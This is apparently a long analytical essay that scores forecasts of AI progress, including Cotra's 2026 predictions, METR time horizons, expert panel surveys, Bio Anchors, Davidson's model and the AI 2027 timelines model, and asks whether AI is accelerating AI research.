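In January, she forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The record was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast extended the existing trend. Her median revenue forecast was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. She described the median as roughly a fivefold increase, which would be about $150 billion, but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from.

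Her median forecast for the longest time horizon was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The starting point was also uncertain. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the 95 percent interval was more than 20 hours. Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

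By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. She also pointed to AI agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she argued that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones. A team can divide a month's work more easily than the debugging of a failing test. If AI agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably and manage the division of labor, they might be able to continue almost indefinitely, and their measured horizons would rise sharply.

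However, a forecaster could have reached her new number without any of those reasons, by taking the latest measurement and assuming the fastest recent growth would continue. Opus 4.6 came out almost 11 months before the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours, a four-month doubling time gives about 78 hours by December 31, and a three-month doubling time gives about 145.

Shrinking both inputs gives a much lower forecast of about 42 hours at the end of the year. This uses the earlier calculation's reduced horizon of 8.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and its doubling time of 4.6 months.

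On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the longest would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year, almost six weeks later. The table compares the forecasts with both figures.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Horizon | Error against 27 hours | Error against 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | just under 20 hours | 0.4 doublings too low | 0.8 too low |
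| Cotra, January | 24 hours | 0.2 too low | 0.5 too low |
| Shrunk trend, March | 42 hours | 0.6 too high | 0.3 too high |
| Cotra, March | over 100 hours | at least 1.9 too high | at least 1.5 too high |

Cotra's January forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend, but her March revision was too high by far more than the trend was too low. She called the January forecast much too conservative, but so far it is the more accurate of the two. The record would have to double almost twice more between November 20 and the end of the year to reach 100 hours.

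The comparison is uncertain because METR used new tasks, while Cotra's March guess was about AI's true ability on tasks like the old ones, whether or not METR could measure it. Cotra's guess of 100 hours would be right only if the new tasks understate horizons by a factor of about three. ErnestScribbler estimated a factor of 2.3 for errors in human completion times, which would raise 35 hours to about 80. That makes 100 hours unlikely but not impossible. The November figure also covers only public models, and AI companies may have better ones in-house.

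### Ten tasks, scored in August

Cotra had also chosen ten tasks in January, a fairly easy one and a hard one in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of being able to do each easy task by the end of 2026 and about a 20 percent chance for each hard one. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence, with help from two AI models.

| Category | Easy task | Status in August | Hard task | Status in August |
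|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
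| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

The clearest successes came in mathematics. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open research questions with formally checked proofs. Cotra marked the journal paper as ambiguous only because some people doubted AI could explain its results well enough to write one.

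She concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't establish that. Her probabilities implied five milestones by the end of the year. About 60 percent of the forecast period had passed, so an even pace would have produced three. Two had clearly happened, or four if the visual novel and the paper count. The uneven pattern is stronger evidence, with mathematics far ahead of her forecasts and real-world logistics roughly on schedule.

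Cotra also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that AI tends to do well on such tasks. A forecaster who checks only clearly defined milestones may therefore overestimate how quickly AI is improving at other tasks.

### What a standing panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. The wave that opened on April 20, 2026 asked participants to forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

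A seven-month doubling time gives a year-end 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours, exactly the experts' median forecast. The pace METR had measured since 2023, a doubling about every 4.3 months, gives 5.8 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that experts expected over eight months. Since a record can only rise, the year-end figure cannot be far below their median and is likely to be well above it.

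The panel's longer forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave 2030 as the year by which a model would probably reach eight hours at 80 percent success. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that progress would slow until each doubling took more than two years. The two medians may come from different people, but a forecaster who expected such an abrupt slowdown would need a reason for it. Superforecasters chose 2028, and the public chose 2037.

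The panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert estimate was 60 percent (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 percent a year over 15 years. Most of the panel's forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI companies predicted when they warned that AI would soon far surpass people.

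In February 2026, superforecasters on the panel also expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of the superforecasters thought an early win would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, and testers enter new AI systems so often that one might beat the score by luck.

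By July the institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on that test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The forecasts remain open because the agents have not beaten the humans. The result was similar in a separate Metaculus contest over the summer, where the ten best bots as a team lost to ten professionals by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

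The 2026 AI Digest survey closed in January. Its forecasts are for the end of the year, so they can't be scored until then.

### When judgment improved on the trend

Human forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low more often than too high, even among people known for expecting fast progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt lowered the odds of AI research being fully automated before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. Early the next year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described two successive rounds of models that had exceeded expectations. In November, Lifland and colleagues said METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was very unexpected. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

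The large overestimates came after striking new results led people to extrapolate from a single measurement that was probably too high. Forecasters overestimated progress on FrontierMath after o3, and Cotra overestimated growth in time horizons after Opus 4.6. Baseball fans make a similar error when a player starts the season well. Shrinkage corrects for this error and would have removed most of Cotra's overshoot.

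Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best forecasters of AI capabilities did well because they took trend lines seriously, even when the conclusions sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. One famous success is a selective sample, but forecasts in the AI Digest survey were also better on benchmarks than on public opinion.

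On that account, people often help most by choosing which trend to extend. Cotra's January forecast beat the long-run line because she allowed that growth might have sped up, and she moved only about a quarter of the way above it. Judgment also helped on SWE-bench, where respondents knew that the benchmark contained flawed questions and stayed below a trend heading for 95 percent. Judgment was the only method available on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, which had almost no history to extend. It did worst on Cybench, where scores were already rising quickly but people disregarded them in favor of an argument that the rise should stop.

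## How detailed models of AI progress have done

Some forecasters go beyond trends and judgment and build detailed models, which estimate the causes of AI progress separately and calculate a date from them. The best-known models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can score their headline dates. But some of their inputs and near-term predictions are now old enough to check.

### From causes to a date

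Most of these models rely on effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to train an AI system with the quality of its algorithms. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as a product of three inputs:

effective compute = spending × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecaster projects each input, multiplies the projections, and looks for the year when the product reaches the amount some future AI would need.

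Suppose the estimates of the three inputs for 2030 could each be off by a factor of two. If all three are too low by that much, their product is too low by a factor of eight. Independent errors would partly cancel. If each estimate has a standard error of one doubling and the errors are independent, the variances add, so the standard error of the product is √3, or about 1.7, doublings, which is a factor of about 3.3. But the errors may well be related. For example, an investment boom would raise spending on computers and also pay for more researchers to improve the algorithms.

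An eightfold error moves the date by only 1.6 years when effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. An error in the growth rate matters more because it builds up every year. Reaching a trillion times the starting level takes about 22 years at that rate, but about 12 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year.

### Biological anchors

Those two growth rates come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, or Bio Anchors, the most influential forecast of this kind. It estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

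Cotra used biology to make several guesses at the amount of computing needed. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and a far larger one started from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of the guesses and projected effective compute forward until it reached the target. The median date was in the early 2050s (Davidson gives 2053).

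Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He isn't a neutral judge of such models, since he helped write AI 2027, a later scenario based partly on one. But he relied on growth rates from Epoch AI that Cotra didn't have. The expected growth in computing power below is calculated from the other two expected figures.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Measured |
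|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers. She left out the length of training runs, which probably explains much of the remaining error in her forecast of computing power. About three-quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress.

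If the target is a trillion times the starting level, the expected growth rates would reach it in about 2042. Correcting only the growth in computing power moves the date to 2038, and correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves it to 2033. Cotra's actual date was later than 2042, partly because spending can't keep growing at its early pace.

The algorithmic estimate rested mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. Cotra suspected that progress is faster on narrow, well-defined tasks than it would be on the abilities needed for transformative AI, so she chose a slower rate, which Alexander gives as 30 percent. The measured rate was 200 percent. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of that error, and the study for the rest.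 Alexander cites later research finding that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Critics at the time focused on the strange biological anchors, which turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date.

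Cotra's stated uncertainty was also too narrow. According to Alexander, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, observed that some of the main inputs were single values instead of ranges, so the model understated the uncertainty.

The "measured" column isn't final either. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, and a METR model from February 2026 assumes it was growing fivefold a year, not threefold.

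### Davidson's model and its report card

Davidson extended Cotra's framework with a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up further progress. He also allowed for more spending. With the same estimates of the computing power needed, his median date was 2043, ten years earlier than hers.

He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. His answer to the main question changed a lot as he added detail.

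| Version of the model | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Distance divided by speed, human investment only | 8 |
| Human investment modeled more carefully | 12 |
| AI's own contribution added | 5 |
| Median after varying the inputs at random | 3 |

The last version had an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's refinements changed the estimate by a factor of four, but he had no outcomes to check them against. A baseball analyst who refines a projection system can check the following autumn whether the change reduced the error.

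In 2025 John Crox graded the model's inputs, and Alexander reports that putting in Epoch AI's growth rates gives a date of 2030. The growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change came from an estimate, based on little direct evidence, that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

Alexander credits the model because its corrected date matches current expectations. The match shows that people who use the same growth rates today reach similar conclusions, but it doesn't test the model's accuracy, because the event hasn't happened yet.

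### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two versions starts from METR's time horizons at 80 percent success and has five main inputs:

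- The starting horizon is 15 minutes.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months.
- In the accelerating version, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In the exponential version, the doubling time stays the same. The forecasters gave each version a probability of about 40 percent.
- The horizon of a superhuman coder is 1.5 months according to one forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, and 10 years according to another, Eli Lifland.
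- AI increasingly speeds up AI research along the way, in both versions.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, works through the code. Its main objection is to the accelerating curve, on which doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. These times add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. The table shows how little the other inputs matter on this curve. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and counts a month as 167 working hours.

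| Starting horizon | Target horizon | Accelerating | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45 months | 206 months |

Making the starting value 60 billion times lower delays the accelerating curve by only 15 months. A Reddit user tried this in the project's own simulation, and the most likely date was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated runs didn't use the accelerating curve.

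The 10 percent figure largely determines the date, but the original model used it as an exact value and the write-up gave little support for it. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data almost equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, while the other reaches only a few months.

Another criticism was that the model, when run backward, implied that help from AI had made AI research about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that speedup was 3 to 30 percent. The forecasters had entered a reasonable figure for the present without checking what their formula implied for earlier years.

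The second version, which the forecasters preferred, began by estimating when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. The write-up showed a fitted S-curve for this, but the simulation used date ranges the forecasters chose by judgment. Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025. The highest score by the end of that year was 1.13, so his date was too early.

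However, judgment did better than the data on another part of the same curve. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it was barely above the scores AI had already reached. Titotal didn't believe that result either, and the record score then nearly doubled in a year.

### Replies and revisions

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical output. But they defended the accelerating curve, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier for an AI than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They thought it better to estimate an important factor by judgment than to leave it out for lack of data, and they considered their model the least bad one available.

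That argument is a reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't justify assuming 10 percent per doubling or a start at 15 minutes, and the date depends on both.

The project replaced the model in December 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, report that Lifland's median inputs now put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had given January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the exponential one. They divide the larger change, of about five years, as follows:

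| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | about 1 year |
| Other inputs, mainly for time horizons | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 years came from new data, which showed that time horizons at 80 percent success had grown more slowly than expected. Part of the amount in the first row came from fixing a bug and from recognizing that software improvements get harder to find. The published interval was too narrow because such intervals normally reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the modelers will rewrite the equations.

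The next revision moved the forecasts earlier instead. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

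This time the forecasts changed mostly because of new data. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, the forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By November the project expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than an automated coder, to arrive in 2027.

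### Against a plain trend

Elaborate baseball systems such as PECOTA and ZiPS beat Marcel by a small margin, over hundreds of players a year. The AI 2027 model allows one such comparison, because it forecast a quantity that METR kept measuring. The table compares forecasts that start from a time horizon of 15 minutes in early April 2025 with METR's record on two dates in 2026, all at 80 percent success.

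| Forecast | April 20 (actual 1.5 hours) | May 8 (actual 3.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trend, 7-month doubling | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| AI 2027, exponential | 1.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| AI 2027, accelerating | 2.1 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Plain trend, 4-month doubling | 2.2 hours | 2.4 hours |

The model clearly beat the seven-month trend, but it did no better than a four-month doubling time, the middle of the range METR had published in March 2025 for recent progress. The ranking also changed in less than three weeks, when a single new AI model doubled the record.

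These figures again leave out the speed-up from AI research. If that speed-up had made progress 20 percent faster, the accelerating curve would have reached about 4.1 hours by May 8, which is too high by about as much as 2.4 hours is too low. METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, so small differences mean little.

A one-year test reveals little about acceleration because the curves haven't had time to separate. By October 2027, the accelerating curve reaches about 340 hours, while the four-month trend reaches only 45. A test then will be much better, if METR can still measure horizons that long.

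Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the AI 2027 scenario itself, by estimating how fast events were moving relative to it. In February 2026 they estimated that, on the quantitative predictions, overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the events that the scenario places in January 2027 would happen in December 2027.

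The result depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the two forecasters averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A plain average over all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent after dropping some older predictions. Their largest error was overestimating public concern about AI, as the AI Digest respondents had also done.

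Progress could run below 100 percent of the scenario's pace and still be ahead of the forecasters' central estimates, because the scenario was set earlier than those. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that 2027 was never a confident prediction. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

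Bio Anchors can't be compared with a trend in the same way, because in 2020 there was no series like METR's time horizons to extend. It was like a projection for a rookie, where outside information should help most. Some much cruder forecasts based on computing power may still prove more accurate than it. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, though Hans Moravec had used the same general method to predict it for 2010.

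### Simpler models with the same answer

Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours, with 8 inputs instead of 33. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes a loop in which more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, which frees people for the remaining tasks and speeds up software progress. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks and does them quickly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), so automating half the work doubles output per person and automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten. The computing power available for experiments limits how much this extra labor helps.

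In Kwa's simpler model, the median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results mostly hold when it is simplified. He also found a serious weakness in the larger model, which is that changing one input, the rate at which successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

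This resembles Marcel's success, but Marcel is respected because its projections came close to the actual results, while Kwa's model has only come close to another model. Kwa thought a backtest was probably impossible, because the model mainly describes the effect of AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025.

The AI Futures Project found a similar agreement in August. It made three estimates of when the automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and the three dates were close together. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have favored values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had made the estimates.

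### Finding the assumption that matters

If forecasters choose a curve and then choose inputs that feel right, the equations may add little. The blogger Dynomight has argued that a hand-drawn curve may be as informative as the mathematics. The record so far gives no good reason to think the mathematics makes forecasts more accurate.

A model is still easier to correct. Crox could replace Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates with measured ones and see how far the date moved, which is impossible with a curve drawn by hand. Forecasters can also use a model to answer conditional questions, such as how much a cut in computing power would delay a milestone, and to find which assumption deserves the most work.

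The project's simplest model, from August 2026, shows this well. It takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 times for an automated coder. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the automated coder's arrival around May 2028. The table changes one input at a time by a factor of two.

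| Input | Months if half as large | Months if twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed-up, minus one | 26 | 16 |
| Speed-up needed, minus one | 16 | 26 |
| Doubling time | 11 | 42 |

If all three errors are in the same direction, the forecast ranges from 6 to 62 months. For errors of equal size, the doubling time affects the forecast most, but the current speed-up is so uncertain that it matters nearly as much. Kokotajlo took 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible value, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave 4 times. With his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder is 44 months away at the lower value and 13 months away at the higher one. A careful study of how much AI speeds up programmers today, repeated every few months, would therefore narrow the forecast more than adding equations would.

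Such an analysis helps only if the forecaster acts on it. Cotra told readers that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least and gave them a tool for changing its value, but she didn't study algorithmic progress more closely before publishing the date.

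## When to depart from the simple trend

If a hitter breaks his wrist in March, anyone who has heard the news can improve his projection by lowering it. The injury justifies overriding the projection because his past statistics don't reflect it and its effect is large and in an obvious direction. AI forecasters seldom have such a good reason to depart from a trend. Their adjustments have sometimes made their forecasts more accurate and sometimes less, so they need ways to judge a reason before acting on it.

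### Is the record too short to extend?

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but not for tasks it can't do at all or does very badly. For those, he recommends judging a task's difficulty from first principles, by asking how much computation the human brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how much it costs to tell a model whether it has succeeded.

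His evidence is a series of forecasts based on the assumption that future AI would resemble the AI of the day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks that a programmer could specify step by step, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were prominent by 2025.

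The main recent forecast Erdil disputes is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by less than 1 percent over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect 20 percent of work, that automating 23 percent of that work would be profitable, and that doing so would cut its costs by about 15 percent. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for a better version of existing models, but expects AI to do many tasks outside that 20 percent within ten years.

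Trends are also statistically unreliable when scores are near zero. On a test of n questions, the standard error of the log odds of a score p is 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 questions, that is 0.2 at a score of 50 percent and 0.71 at 2 percent. If two models a year apart both score around 2 percent, the standard error of the change is about 1.0. The log odds on OSWorld rose by 1.27 a year, so we can learn very little about the pace of progress from such a comparison.

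A score of zero is even less informative. A model that can solve 1 percent of such questions has a 37 percent chance of getting all 100 wrong. So AI could improve from one success in 10,000 to one in 100, more than three years of progress at OSWorld's pace, and still score zero.

First-principles forecasts can still be inaccurate. Erdil estimated the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. He assumed that roughly 10³⁰ operations had already been used, that at most 10⁴⁵ would be needed, and that the amount needed was equally likely to fall within any power of ten between them. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, then said the true figure should be significantly higher than 10 percent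 because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

The upper limit is a physical bound on how much computation evolution could have performed, and evolution may have performed far less. With a limit of 10³⁶, the same calculation gives 50 percent instead of 20. Erdil's list of failed extrapolations is also selective, because it leaves out tasks that people correctly expected to stay hard. A fair test would count how many of the tasks people said AI couldn't do in 2016 it could do by 2025.

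Erdil limits his argument to forecasts more than a few years ahead. He gives no reason to abandon the trend when forecasting next year's score on a benchmark where models already do fairly well.

Baseball forecasters don't project rookies from first principles. They use minor-league records, and they can estimate how to convert them from hitters who have played in both leagues. That extra information helped a good deal in 2014 but not in 2015. AI has several possible equivalents:

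- **A related skill with a longer record.** Time horizons for operating a computer have trailed those for software by about two years, so the earlier record for software is a rough guide to computer use.
- **Partial progress.** Patel and colleagues' measure of how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution improves before the model can solve the problem.
- **Repeated attempts.** A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will usually fail a single try, but its success rate over 1,000 tries can show whether it is improving.

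The difficult part is converting scores on an easier test into scores on a harder one. To estimate the conversion, a forecaster needs models that score above zero on both tests. When every model scores zero on the harder test, the easier one is like a minor league from which no player has yet been promoted. The forecaster then has to borrow a conversion from other pairs of tests and should allow for a large error.

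### Has the process changed?

A long record can also mislead if the process behind it changes. The best-known example in AI is reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Nobody can date a change exactly with so few models, but the first speedup came five months before o1's release, which suggests that reasoning training may not be the whole explanation.

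A few unusual models could create a false break in a trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checks for this by comparing a straight line with a line that bends, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. It repeats the comparison a few thousand times, each time removing a random fifth of the data, and concludes that the bent line fits better. This check would not catch an error that affects all the recent models, such as wrong figures for how long the longest tasks take people.

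Both analyses could draw on later data, but at first a real change looks just like a lucky result. Suppose the leading index score has been rising by 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter, and a new model scores 7.5 points higher than the leader of three months earlier. The extra 3.75 points could be measurement error, a one-time jump or the start of growth at twice the old rate. The table shows the expected gain over the starting score in each case.

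| Explanation | 3 months (observed) | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| One-time jump | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Doubled growth rate | 7.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 30.0 |

If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1. One more model at six months therefore won't be enough to show which explanation is right. By nine months, a doubled growth rate should be distinguishable from the other two explanations. The predictions for measurement error and a one-time jump stay 3.75 points apart however long the forecaster waits, so telling those two apart takes several more models.

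Evidence of a cause can help a forecaster recognize a change in the trend sooner. Leaving jumps aside, a gain of 7.5 points is about 4.8 times as likely if the growth rate has doubled as if it hasn't. AI's growth rate has changed noticeably once or twice since 2019, or in roughly 5 percent of quarters. If the forecaster starts with a 5 percent probability of a doubling, the 7.5-point gain raises it to 20 percent. If a promising new training method had already led the forecaster to start at 20 percent, the same gain would raise the probability to 54 percent.

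In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR examined a different possible cause, AI that speeds up AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks there studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

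The evidence that something sped up is fairly good. Mowshowitz notes that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos would fit the public models alone, but not the internal ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump also fits the full data well if the growth rate afterward is 1.63 times the earlier one.

The cause is harder to establish, partly because a total can accelerate even when none of its parts do. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company growing 3.5-fold a year starts with 90 percent of revenue and one growing tenfold has the rest, their total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first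 year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

Something similar may have happened with AI capabilities. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by separating the index by company. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, and nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same gain from reasoning training, a year later.

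METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its finding about training compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can shift compute to reasoning training without increasing its total compute any faster. But the two explanations make different predictions.

| Evidence | If AI is speeding up research | If reasoning training arrived late |
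|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace over the next year | Rises further as its models improve | Stays at the new level or slows |
| Other developers | Speed up once they have equally useful models | Have already had their speed-up |
| Researchers' productivity | Rises before the new models' scores do | Need not change |

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) looked for such a speed-up at OpenAI, using data the company published in November. Researchers' use of AI coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, and they were changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. It is some evidence, but a shortage of computing power could also limit the number of experiments, and AI might still help researchers choose better ones.

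A forecaster can also ask whether the proposed cause is large enough to produce the predicted change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what it would take to double the pace of overall progress. If training compute and better algorithms contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If those also matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor.

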